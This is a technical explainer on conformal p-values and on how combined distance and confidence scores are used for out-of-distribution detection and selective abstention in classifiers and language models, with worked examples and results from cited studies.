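A rank sum or a HUQ score orders inputs, but the operator still has to choose a threshold. P-values make that choice easier because they measure how unusual a score would be for an in-domain input. Statistical tests can then combine several p-values and limit how often the system refuses in-domain inputs.

### From percentile ranks to p-values

Take $n$ in-domain texts that played no part in training the model or fitting the density score. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be their scores, with higher values meaning more doubt. The conformal p-value of a new text with score $s$ is

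$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

With 99 held-out scores, a new score that exceeds 95 of them has a p-value of (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. If the new text is also in-domain, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the texts are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 texts is equally likely.

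If $R$ held-out scores are below $s$ and there are no ties, then $p=1-R/(n+1)$. The percentile rank is the fraction $R/n$, so the p-value is almost exactly one minus the percentile rank. In the example, the percentile rank is 0.96 and the p-value is 0.05. Rank fusion and p-value fusion therefore start from the same quantity. Rank fusion averages the ranks to produce a new ordering, whereas p-value fusion compares the p-values with thresholds that have a known false-alarm rate, the share of in-domain inputs that the system refuses.

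An operator can get the same guarantee for a rank-based hybrid. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes how to convert the output of almost any outlier detector into a conformal p-value. This also works for a hybrid score with fixed settings and its own reference set. The operator computes the hybrid score for a separate set of held-out texts and refuses a new text if its p-value is 0.05 or less. The false-alarm rate is then at most 5%, averaged over possible held-out sets. The choice between rank fusion and p-value fusion therefore mainly affects which unfamiliar inputs the system catches.

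### Three tests for one input

Suppose a text has $K$ p-values, one for each score. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the text is in-domain. At level $\alpha$, the Bonferroni test refuses the text if its smallest p-value is at most $\alpha/K$. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and refuses the text if the $j$-th one is at most $j\alpha/K$ for at least one $j$. (Statisticians normally use it to choose which of many hypotheses to reject. Here, one rejection is enough to refuse the text.)

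Fisher's method multiplies the p-values. If their product is $t$, the combined p-value is

$$p_{\mathrm{Fisher}}=t\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!},$$

which for two scores is $t(1-\ln t)$. The other two tests also have combined p-values: $K$ times the smallest p-value for Bonferroni, and the smallest value of $K/j$ times the $j$-th p-value for Benjamini–Hochberg. Each test refuses the text if its combined p-value is at most 0.05.

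| Distance and confidence p-values | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.03 and 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 and 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With p-values of 0.04 and 0.04, Benjamini–Hochberg refuses the text because both are below 0.05, but Bonferroni accepts it because neither is below 0.025. With 0.03 and 0.90, all three tests accept the text. The main difference between the methods, shown in the last two rows, is that Fisher's method responds to several moderate signs of doubt, while the other two respond to one strong sign.

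According to Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2026), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, every way of combining p-values is the best against some kind of outlier. They also warn that trying several tests and keeping the one with the most appealing result inflates the false-alarm rate. An operator should therefore choose the test before computing the p-values, or on separate data.

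All three tests also reject the soup recipe, which is very far from the training data but confidently classified. HUQ with equal weights ranks it in the middle. The recipe's distance p-value is 0.001 and its confidence p-value is 1, so the combined p-value is 0.002 for Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg and 0.008 for Fisher.

### Why dependence matters

Fisher's formula assumes that the p-values of an in-domain text are independent. The p-values for distance and confidence usually aren't, because both scores come from the same embedding. For example, an embedding midway between two class means is far from both and gets a low top probability.

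The extreme case is two scores that always have the same p-value. Fisher's combined p-value is then at most 0.05 whenever the shared p-value is at most 0.093, so the test refuses 9.3% of in-domain texts instead of 5%. With five identical scores, it refuses 16%, because it counts the same evidence five times. If two scores tended to move in opposite directions, the test could refuse fewer than 5%.

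In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) use Fisher's method to detect unusual video clips and other time series. They apply randomly chosen transformations, such as reversing a clip, and get a p-value from how well a model can identify each one. They describe the p-values as independent because they sample the transformations independently. But all the transformations apply to the same clip, so an unusual but in-domain clip could lower several p-values at once.

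Bonferroni works under any dependence, because two tests that each reject 2.5% of in-domain texts can't reject more than 5% together. Benjamini–Hochberg works for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. Dividing its limits by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$ makes it work under any dependence.

For two scores, this correction lowers the limits from 0.025 and 0.05 to 0.017 and 0.033. Benjamini–Hochberg then no longer refuses the text with p-values of 0.04 and 0.04, which was the example in its favour. It also accepts the text with 0.02 and 0.90, which Bonferroni refuses. With two scores, the corrected test is therefore not clearly better than Bonferroni. Another solution keeps Fisher's product but sets its threshold using held-out texts instead of the formula, so the scores don't need to be independent.

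### A test with many scores

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) developed the corrected Benjamini–Hochberg test for unfamiliar inputs in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They object to simply adding the two scores because the scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose the scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 on in-domain inputs. If unfamiliar inputs have a distance score 3 higher and an uncertainty score 3 lower, the sum has the same distribution for both groups. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the sum then detects 5% of unfamiliar inputs, while uncorrected Benjamini–Hochberg detects about 85%. If both scores are instead 2 higher, the sum detects 88% and uncorrected Benjamini–Hochberg 78%.

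Their algorithm computes $K$ conformal p-values, sorts them, and refuses the input if for some $j$ the $j$-th smallest satisfies

$$p_{(j)}\le\frac{j\,\alpha}{K(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K}1/i}.$$

The sum corrects for dependence between the scores, and the factor $1+\epsilon$ allows for an unlucky held-out set. The basic conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible held-out sets, so an operator who uses the same set for a year could have too high a false-alarm rate the whole time. With 99 held-out texts and one score, the actual false-alarm rate of a test at level 0.05 averages 5% but has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. With 999 texts, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

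In this case, the theorem by Magesh and colleagues shows that if the held-out set is large enough, the test has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The required size depends on $K$, $\alpha$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, but not on the model or the data. It is about 720 inputs for two scores with $\alpha=0.05$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, and about 10,600 for eleven scores with $\alpha=0.1$ and the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. A larger $\epsilon$ reduces the required size but makes the limits stricter, so the test detects fewer unfamiliar inputs.

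The experiments use only images, and the in-domain images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The scores are Mahalanobis distances from several layers, the Gram score, which measures unusual correlations between features in those layers, and the energy score, which serves as the confidence measure. This makes eleven scores for a ResNet34 classifier and nine for a DenseNet. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images detected at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

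| Classifier and unfamiliar images | Distance, one layer | Energy | Distance, several layers | Distance, several layers + energy | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, house numbers | 82.8 | 73.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 | 97.1 |
| ResNet34, ImageNet | 85.5 | 76.8 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| DenseNet, house numbers | 93.0 | 42.4 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 82.8 | 94.9 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 97.2 |

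Most of the gain often comes from combining distances from several layers. Adding energy to these distances improves detection in six of the eight comparisons where CIFAR-10 supplies the in-domain images, by at most 4 points. Adding energy never helps when the in-domain images are house numbers, but the distances alone already detect nearly all the unfamiliar images in that case. The full combination performs consistently across datasets, which is useful because an operator doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

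Adding a poor score can also weaken the test, because each extra score makes the limits stricter. Magesh and colleagues left out energy for a classifier with 100 classes because they expected it to be unreliable. Even so, when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the Gram score alone detected 77.9% of them on the DenseNet, while its combination with the distances detected 70.8%.

The corrected Benjamini–Hochberg test detects up to 3.5 points more than Bonferroni. It also beats what the paper calls naive averaging, for example by 97.1% to 81.1% on the ResNet34 with house numbers. This baseline is actually a vote that refuses an image if at least half of its scores exceed their thresholds. The experiments don't compare p-value fusion with a sum of ranks.

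### Testing many inputs at once

A platform that tests thousands of comments against the same held-out set has a different problem. Even if each comment has only one score, all the p-values depend on the same held-out scores. If those scores happen to be unusually low, all the p-values will be too small.

Bates and colleagues prove that this makes Fisher's method invalid as a test of whether a batch contains any outliers. For $n$ held-out texts, the correlation between the p-values of two in-domain texts is only $1/(n+2)$, but these correlations add up over a large batch. If the batch is three times as large as the held-out set, a test at level 0.05 raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. As the batch grows further, the rate approaches 50%. A suitable adjustment to Fisher's threshold fixes the problem.

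Benjamini–Hochberg is valid here without the correction for arbitrary dependence, because the shared held-out set produces a suitable kind of positive dependence. The procedure controls the false discovery rate, here the expected share of in-domain comments among those the platform flags as unfamiliar. Magesh and colleagues note that the proof of validity doesn't extend to several scores of one input, so they need the correction.

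A batch test can detect that some comments are unfamiliar without identifying which ones, so it may be useful for monitoring but not for deciding which comments to refuse.

### Refusing familiar inputs and accepting wrong answers

Limiting the false-alarm rate does not limit the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 in-domain comments and gets 100 of them wrong. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% refuses about 50. The error rate on the rest is 5.3% if all 50 are errors and 10.5% if none are, and the guarantee holds in either case. If 200 out-of-scope comments are added and the test fails to detect half of them, the error rate on accepted comments rises to between 14% and 19%, counting every accepted out-of-scope comment as an error. The false-alarm rate is still 5%.

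Magesh and colleagues want "out-of-distribution" to include inputs on which the model's answer is untrustworthy. But their held-out set is a sample of in-domain images, chosen whether or not the classifier gets them right, so errors that are common in that sample look normal to the test.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, change the held-out set to make the test more relevant to errors. They sample 20 answers to each prompt and keep only prompts where at least 18 overlap sufficiently with the reference answer. The null hypothesis is now that the model answers the prompt correctly, so the test limits how often the system refuses such prompts, but it still doesn't limit the error rate of accepted answers.

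The combination uses four scores, all based on how much the sampled answers agree. None uses embedding distance. In tests of four language models on the question sets CoQA and TriviaQA, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combination detected the largest share of unreliable prompts in three of the eight tests and was never the worst method. For the DeepSeek model, word overlap between answers detected 73% on CoQA, more than any other method, but only 45% on TriviaQA. The combination detected 68% on CoQA and 91% on TriviaQA. It is therefore a reasonable choice when the operator doesn't know which score will work.

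However, Li and colleagues adjusted the limits empirically to get a false-alarm rate of 10%, so these results don't depend on the theorem. They acknowledge that their 1,000 held-out prompts are too few for a strong guarantee. With $\epsilon=1$, the condition for four scores would give only about 68% confidence.

### Selecting outputs that are probably right

Conformal selection does target errors. Its null hypothesis is that an output is wrong, and rejecting it means accepting the output. The method needs $n$ labelled outputs and a score $g$ that is higher for outputs more likely to be right. The p-value of a new output with score $g$ is

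$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\text{output }i\text{ is wrong and }g_i\ge g\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means that few wrong outputs in the labelled set scored as high as the new output. If the outputs are exchangeable, the probability that a new output is wrong and has a p-value of at most $t$ is at most $t$.

Accepting every output with a p-value of at most 0.05 limits wrong accepted outputs to 5% of all outputs, so if the system accepts only a fifth of them, a quarter of the accepted outputs could be wrong. The method therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a whole batch. With $m$ new outputs and a target error rate $q$ among accepted outputs, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $qk/m$, and accepts the outputs with the $k$ smallest p-values.

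Suppose there are 999 labelled outputs, 500 new ones and a target of 5%. At one possible threshold, 300 new outputs and 25 wrong labelled outputs score at least that high. The p-value there is (1 + 25)/1,000 = 0.026, below the limit of 0.05 × 300/500 = 0.03, so the system can accept the 300 outputs. About 13 of them, or 4.3%, are expected to be wrong. At a lower threshold, with 400 new outputs and 50 wrong labelled ones, the p-value is 0.051, above the limit of 0.04, so the system can't accept all 400.

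The false discovery rate is now the expected share of errors among the accepted outputs, which is the expected selective risk. If the system accepts nothing, the share counts as zero. The guarantee is an average over repeated batches and labelled sets, so a single batch can exceed the target error rate. It also holds for a useless score, but the system would then accept few or no outputs unless its overall error rate was already low. A better hybrid score increases coverage at the same target error rate.

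*Conformal Alignment* (2024) applies this idea to the outputs of large pretrained models, such as radiology reports. It trains a predictor of whether an output meets a chosen quality standard, then selects outputs so that, on average, a prescribed share of those selected meets the standard. Human experts can assess the rest. The predictor could use distance and confidence as features, if the operator trains it on one set of labelled outputs and computes the p-values with another.

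Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, test a hybrid of this kind on text. They track how each layer of the model changes a token's hidden state, and use these features to compute the token's Mahalanobis distances to tokens from correct answers and to tokens from wrong ones. A set of decision trees combines the two distances with the token's probability to produce an adjusted probability. The answer's score is its perplexity, computed from the adjusted probabilities.

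The operator chooses how often the model should answer and sets the threshold at the matching quantile of the held-out scores. Xu and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers given:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{answered})\ge\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)}\cdot\frac{c}{n}.$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the chosen share of questions to answer, $c/n$ is the model's accuracy on the held-out questions, and $1-\beta$ is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the system keeps. If the model is right on 40% of 1,000 held-out questions, and the system answers half of all questions and keeps 80% of the correct answers, the bound is about 64%.

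Xu and colleagues call this a finite-sample guarantee, but their derivation assumes that $c/n$ is the model's true accuracy. $c/n$ is only an estimate, and with 200 held-out questions its standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points. The formula is therefore better understood as an estimate of accuracy than as a strict lower bound.

The table shows how well the hybrid and three baselines separate Gemma 3 4B's right answers from its wrong ones, measured by AUROC. ATRMD is the token-level relative distance, and SAR is the sampling-based score.

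| Dataset | Perplexity | ATRMD | SAR | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQuestions | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SciQ | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The hybrid has the highest value on every dataset, with a large gain on TruthfulQA and almost none on CommonsenseQA. On average, 75.0% of the answers it accepts under conformal abstention are correct. However, the hybrid learns from labelled answers from the same datasets, while the baselines in the table don't. Shuffling each group of features shows that they all contribute, but this doesn't isolate the benefit of adding distance to confidence. A fairer comparison would train the same decision trees on token probabilities alone and on the two distances alone.

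The method also combines the signals before setting a threshold, instead of giving each its own p-value. The direct evidence for combining distance and confidence as p-values therefore still comes from the image experiments by Magesh and colleagues.

### What shift does to the guarantees

A familiarity test's guarantee covers only in-domain inputs, so it still holds when more unfamiliar inputs arrive. It can fail when the in-domain texts change. If new slang makes ordinary comments more distant from the training data than the held-out comments are, the test rejects more than the chosen share of ordinary comments until the operator updates the held-out set.

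Conformal selection is more vulnerable, because its guarantee covers all the new outputs and requires them to be exchangeable with the labelled ones. In the example with 300 accepted outputs, suppose a shift triples the error rate at each score. The expected number of errors then rises from 13 to 39, or 13% of accepted outputs, against a target of 5%. The p-values don't reflect this change because they are computed only from the new outputs' scores and the old labelled data.

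A distance feature can help if it gives the shifted outputs lower scores. But the predictor learns how much distance matters from labelled examples. If those examples are all in-domain, distance may hardly predict errors among them, and the predictor will give it little weight. To restore the guarantee, the operator needs labelled outputs from the new distribution, including responses to out-of-scope inputs if the system will receive any.

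Another option is to refuse unfamiliar texts with a distance test before running conformal selection. The operator must then apply the same test to the labelled outputs. In *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024) selected some houses and predicted a price range for each that should have contained the true price 90% of the time. Because they calibrated the ranges on all houses, the ranges contained the true price for only 61.5% of the selected ones. Applying the selection rule to the calibration houses too raised this to 91.4%.

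For text, this filtering keeps the labelled and new outputs comparable if they were exchangeable before filtering. It can also remove many shifted texts, but those that pass the distance test may still have a different error rate from the labelled outputs, in which case the guarantee doesn't hold.

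## How the mix of test inputs decides which signal wins

The share of shifted inputs affects both the guarantees and which score works better. With the same model and scores, confidence can leave fewer errors than distance on one test set and more on another, just because the second set contains more shifted inputs or the system abstains more often. A published comparison of two scores therefore depends partly on the test set.

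### Four groups of comments

Suppose a classifier is confident about 80% of in-domain comments and gets 2% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 20% and gets 30% of those wrong. On shifted comments from another site, it is confident about 70% and gets 40% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 30% and gets 60% of those wrong. The confidence score shows only whether the classifier is confident or unsure about a comment. The distance score separates the two sites perfectly but doesn't help predict errors within either site. The system picks at random among comments with the same score.

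The best combination abstains on the groups from the highest error rate to the lowest: the unsure shifted comments (60%), the confident shifted ones (40%), the unsure in-domain ones (30%) and the confident in-domain ones (2%). A weighted sum of the two scores gives this order whenever distance has the larger weight. The table shows the error rate on the comments the system still answers.

| Shifted share | Abstention rate | Confidence | Distance | Best combination |
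|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2.0% | 7.6% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 21% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 21.5% | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 19.7% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 19.7% | 7.6% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 30% | 40.0% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

For the second row, take 1,000 comments. Of the 900 in-domain comments, 720 are confident and 180 unsure. Of the 100 shifted comments, 70 are confident and 30 unsure. Rejecting by confidence removes all 210 unsure comments. The remaining 790 contain 14.4 expected errors from in-domain comments and 28 from shifted ones, an error rate of 5.4%. Rejecting by distance removes the 100 shifted comments and then 110 in-domain comments at random, so the error rate stays at the in-domain rate of 7.6%. The best combination removes the 100 shifted comments and 110 of the unsure in-domain ones, which leaves 35.4 expected errors.

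A hybrid helps when both kinds of error are present and the abstention rate forces the system to choose among the in-domain inputs or among the shifted ones. In the fourth row, both kinds are present, but exactly half the comments are shifted and the system refuses half, so distance alone picks the right ones. If the system refused 60%, it would need confidence to choose among the in-domain comments as well, and if it refused only 20%, it would need confidence to choose among the shifted ones. AURC averages over all abstention rates, so it can show a gain for a hybrid that doesn't help at the rate an operator needs.

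Distance separates in-domain comments from shifted ones, so it can't help decide which comments to refuse when all of them are in-domain (first row) or all are shifted (last row). This is true even though the classifier is much less accurate in the last row.

In practice, distance usually separates the sources imperfectly, and it may also order the inputs within a source. The experiments below show how much of the pattern remains.

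### Question answering with a half-shifted test set

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a BERT-based model on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model answers a question by marking a span of text in a given passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each test set contained 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which include questions about news articles and trivia questions with snippets from the web. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, 40% to 48% of those from four of the other datasets, and 18% of those from the fifth, SearchQA.

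Softmax response does badly on this mixture because it applies a single threshold to both halves, even though the same probability corresponds to different accuracy in each. At a top probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets.

Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether an answer is right. It is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it uses seven features: the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage. None of these is an embedding distance, but passage length partly indicates which dataset a question came from because it differs greatly between the datasets. They trained the calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a "known" shifted dataset, which was always different from the shifted dataset in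 the test. They used another 800 questions to choose its settings.

The table shows the percentage of questions the system can answer while meeting a required accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of known and unknown shifted datasets.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9 | 14.3 |
| Softmax response | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
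| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known shifted data | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The outlier detector is the closest thing here to a pure distance score. It uses the same features, training data and type of model as the best calibrator, but predicts whether a question comes from SQuAD instead of whether the answer is right. Changing only the target lowers coverage from 56.1% to 37.9%, because refusing unfamiliar questions discards too many that the model would have answered correctly.

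The calibrator's advantage comes almost entirely from answering more of the familiar questions, those from SQuAD. At 80% accuracy, it answers about 3,030 SQuAD questions and 1,450 from the shifted half of the test set, while softmax response answers about 2,380 and 1,480. Softmax response needs a threshold high enough to exclude overconfident wrong answers on the shifted half, and that threshold also excludes many correct answers on SQuAD.

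Both kinds of feature are necessary. Without passage length, coverage at 80% accuracy falls from 56.1% to 51.7%, which is more than half of the improvement over softmax response. Without the softmax probabilities, coverage falls to 24.6%. Passage length is partly a sign of the source, but Kamath and colleagues point out that a longer passage also contains more possible answers.

They then varied the share of SQuAD questions from none to all, in both the calibrator's training data and the test data. The calibrator's advantage was close to zero at both ends and clear in between, as in the example. This supports the claim that a second signal helps when the test inputs are mixed. But because the two shares changed together, the experiment doesn't measure how much a wrong guess about the mixture would hurt performance.

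The calibrator beat softmax response for every pair of shifted datasets, one seen in training and the other used for testing, but by more when the two were similar. Training on TriviaQA helped most with SearchQA, and vice versa; both use web snippets as passages. Training on NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, also helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. If an operator can collect labelled questions from the actual new source, adding them to the question-answering model's own training data and relying on softmax response works better than training a calibrator on them (an AURC of 16.4% versus 17.9%).

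Some answers counted as errors weren't really wrong. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident mistakes from each of two dataset pairs and found that 62 in one pair and 34 in the other were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans. The true gap between the calibrator and a perfect ordering is probably smaller than the table shows.

The mixture also left out inputs that look familiar but have no right answer. A later version of SQuAD contains such questions, written to resemble answerable ones. When Kamath and colleagues used low scores to flag them, the system got 53.1% of the questions right with softmax response and 54.0% with the calibrator, against 48.9% for a baseline that always makes the most common choice. If many inputs are like this, reweighting the existing signals is unlikely to help much.

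### Where the translation curves cross

In the translation experiment by Ren and colleagues, the translations the system keeps are better when it abstains based on distance rather than perplexity, but only if it abstains on more than 65% of sentences. At lower rates, perplexity works better. They conclude that distance is better at rejecting texts far from the training domain and perplexity is better at rejecting nearer ones.

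For the four groups of comments, the better signal similarly changes as the abstention rate rises. When half the comments are shifted, confidence is slightly better than distance up to an abstention rate of about 27%, because rejecting low-confidence answers first removes the shifted comments that the model is most likely to get wrong. Above that rate, distance is better, because the model is confident about all the remaining comments, and rejecting more of them by confidence removes some in-domain comments that it nearly always gets right.

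In translation, the legal sentences are close to the training data and well translated, which probably makes distance more useful at high abstention rates. A system that keeps only the nearest third of inputs would keep many of these sentences. At low abstention rates, the system has to choose among Koran verses, subtitles and Reddit comments, and distance is little help with that choice.

In summarization, distance beats perplexity at almost every abstention rate. But half of the rated documents were Reddit stories or chat dialogues, which the model summarized badly. A news service that rarely receives chat dialogues has a different mix, so its curves could cross somewhere else or not at all. The 65% crossing point in translation is therefore specific to this pool of sentences. Few translation services would refuse two thirds of their inputs, so for most of them perplexity would be the better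 single score on this pool, and combining it with distance would be better still.

### Gains and the difference between training and test texts

Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to explain why HUQ, their rank-based hybrid, outperforms its base scores on some datasets but not others. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish training texts from test texts using their ELECTRA embeddings. A high F1 means the two sets are easy to tell apart, which they take as a sign of shift.

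The table compares this F1 with the summed AURC for softmax response (SR) and DDU's density estimate. The last three columns give the gain from HUQ with each of three density scores. Each gain is the percentage by which the AURC of the better base score exceeds HUQ's, so a negative value means HUQ did worse.

| Dataset | F1 | SR | DDU | Gain with DDU | Gain with MD | Gain with RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
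| ToxiGen | 0.00 | 71.0 | 76.3 | 11.1 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| SST-5 | 0.00 | 446 | 448 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| ParaDetox | 0.02 | 27.2 | 15.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 | 433 | 398 | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.9 |
| Twitter | 0.35 | 887 | 915 | 1.9 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| ImplicitHate | 0.66 | 380 | 386 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Jigsaw | 0.69 | 112 | 171 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Amazon | 0.75 | 3,529 | 4,711 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

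For DDU, the gain falls as the sets become easier to tell apart, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 (the paper omits the minus sign). The correlation is much weaker for the other density scores, at −0.3 for Mahalanobis distance and −0.2 for RDE. With only eight datasets, neither of these values is evidence of a relationship. Average gains still differ in the expected direction. For Mahalanobis distance, the gain averages 6.2% on the first four datasets and 1.3% on the last four, although 20 Newsgroups accounts for much of the difference.

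Vazhentsev and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that, under a large shift, most mistakes occur on unfamiliar texts, which the density score already handles, so confidence adds little. This implies that the density score should do well on the last four datasets, but softmax response beats DDU on all four. The margin is wide on Jigsaw and the Amazon reviews, but on ImplicitHate it is well within the spread between training runs. Jigsaw is a partial exception, since Mahalanobis distance and RDE both beat softmax response there with ELECTRA, though not with BERT. DDU clearly beats softmax response only on ParaDetox and 20 Newsgroups, where training and test texts are hard to tell apart.

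Elsewhere in the same paper, they explain the poor density results on Twitter, Jigsaw and the Amazon reviews in almost the opposite way, saying that most mistakes there come from ambiguity. This explanation fits the AURC values better. It is especially plausible for Twitter, because disputed tweets were chosen for the test set. The shift is therefore towards ambiguous inputs, which only confidence can identify as risky.

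A second possibility is that the test texts are too uniform. The logistic regression measures how much the test set as a whole differs from the training set, not how varied the test set is. If nearly all test texts are far from the training data, they are easy to recognise as test texts, but their distances don't show which of them the classifier gets wrong. The last row of the example shows this case, which is also one end of the range that Kamath and colleagues tested.

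How HUQ's settings are chosen may also matter, because the validation texts have the training set's mix rather than the test set's. For every negative gain in the table, the search chose settings that didn't suit the test texts. Five of the six negative gains are on the last four datasets, but this is weak evidence because all six are smaller than the spread between training runs.

The F1 values may be misleading because F1 depends on the sizes of the two sets. If 60% of the texts were test texts, a classifier that labelled everything as a test text would get an F1 of 0.75, the value for Amazon, even if the sets were identical. Vazhentsev and colleagues used only a tenth of the Amazon training data but did not reduce the test set, which could partly explain its high F1. A small test set can push F1 towards zero despite a real difference. AUROC would avoid this problem. Their plots of the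 embeddings show regions of the Twitter and ImplicitHate test sets that the training data don't cover, so at least some of the shift is real.

Comparing the model's error rates on near and far test texts at the same confidence would help decide between these explanations. If the model is wrong more often on far texts, the settings probably explain why adding distance brought no gain. Otherwise, no weight on distance would have helped.

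### Stronger shifts and other kinds of shift

More recent studies mainly vary the strength or kind of shift, which corresponds to changing the error rates in the example rather than the shares. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies five levels of corruption to photographs and also tests a cancer detector on images from a hospital system absent from its training data. As the shift grows, the classifier makes more errors. Abstention also becomes worse at finding them, so the accuracy-coverage curve falls further below the best curve possible at the classifier's accuracy. The paper recommends combining selective prediction with better ranking or a check for shift.

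Distance from the training data is not always a reliable signal for abstaining when test inputs shift. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) trains text classifiers in five languages, then tests them on texts from other sources and in two additional languages. In-domain, abstaining on 1% to 15% of texts consistently improves F1, and no score for choosing those texts is clearly the best. Under shift, the improvements are smaller and less stable. Mahalanobis distance and two other outlier scores vary the most, and abstaining on the most distant texts sometimes lowers F1.

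If all the test texts come from new sources, the example implies that distance will add nothing, but not that it will lower F1. Abstention lowers F1 only if the system discards texts that it classifies better than average, so in those cases distance is misleading.

### Choosing weights for an unknown mix

The best weight on distance depends on the mix in a way that can be written out. Let $\pi$ be the share of in-domain inputs, $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{sh}}$ the densities of in-domain and shifted inputs, and $e(x)$ the probability that the model is wrong about $x$ if $x$ is shifted. Suppose the budget lets the system abstain whenever the probability of error exceeds $\lambda$. If the model's probabilities are exact in-domain, the system should abstain when

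$$(1-m(x))+\big(e(x)-\lambda\big)\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{sh}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}>\lambda.$$

This has the same form as the cost-based rule, but gives the weight on the density ratio explicitly. If the shifted share rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, the weight becomes nine times as large. The weight also depends on the abstention budget, through $\lambda$. If the model is wrong about shifted inputs less often than $\lambda$, the weight is negative and a large distance is no reason to abstain. Narasimhan and colleagues likewise note that the constants in their rule depend on the in-domain share, the abstention budget and the cost of an error.

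In the example, distance should have the larger weight whatever the mix, because it separates the two sites perfectly. The mix starts to affect the order of abstention once distance makes mistakes. Suppose distance flags all shifted comments but also a tenth of in-domain ones, at the same rate whether the model is confident or unsure. When 10% of comments are shifted, about half of the flagged, confident comments are false alarms, and the model is wrong on 21% of the whole group. It is wrong on 30% of the unflagged, unsure comments, so the system should reject those first. When half of the comments are shifted, the model is wrong on 36% of the flagged, confident group, so the system should reject that group first. The order reverses when about 24% of comments are shifted.

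The next table compares three fixed weights on this imperfect distance score. With no weight, the system uses only confidence. With a light weight, it first rejects comments it is unsure about and uses distance to break ties. With a heavy weight, it first rejects comments that the distance score flags and uses confidence to choose among them.

| Weight on distance | No shifted comments, 20% abstention | 10% shifted, 21% abstention | 50% shifted, 50% abstention |
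|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 5.4% | 19.7% |
| Light | 2.0% | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| Heavy | 4.8% | 7.0% | 10.5% |

An operator who tunes the weight on in-domain data alone sees only the first column, where zero weight and a light weight do equally well and a heavy weight does worse. The operator therefore has no reason to choose anything but zero. If half the comments later come from the other site, the error rate with zero weight is nearly double the rate with a heavy weight. An operator who doesn't know the future mix could instead choose the weight with the smallest worst-case gap from the best of the three. That is the light weight, with a gap of at most 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the heavy weight and 9.3 for zero weight.

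The light weight on distance works so well partly because confidence has only two levels here, so distance often breaks ties. Real confidence scores rarely tie, so the weight would have to be larger to have any effect, and it would then also reduce in-domain performance somewhat.

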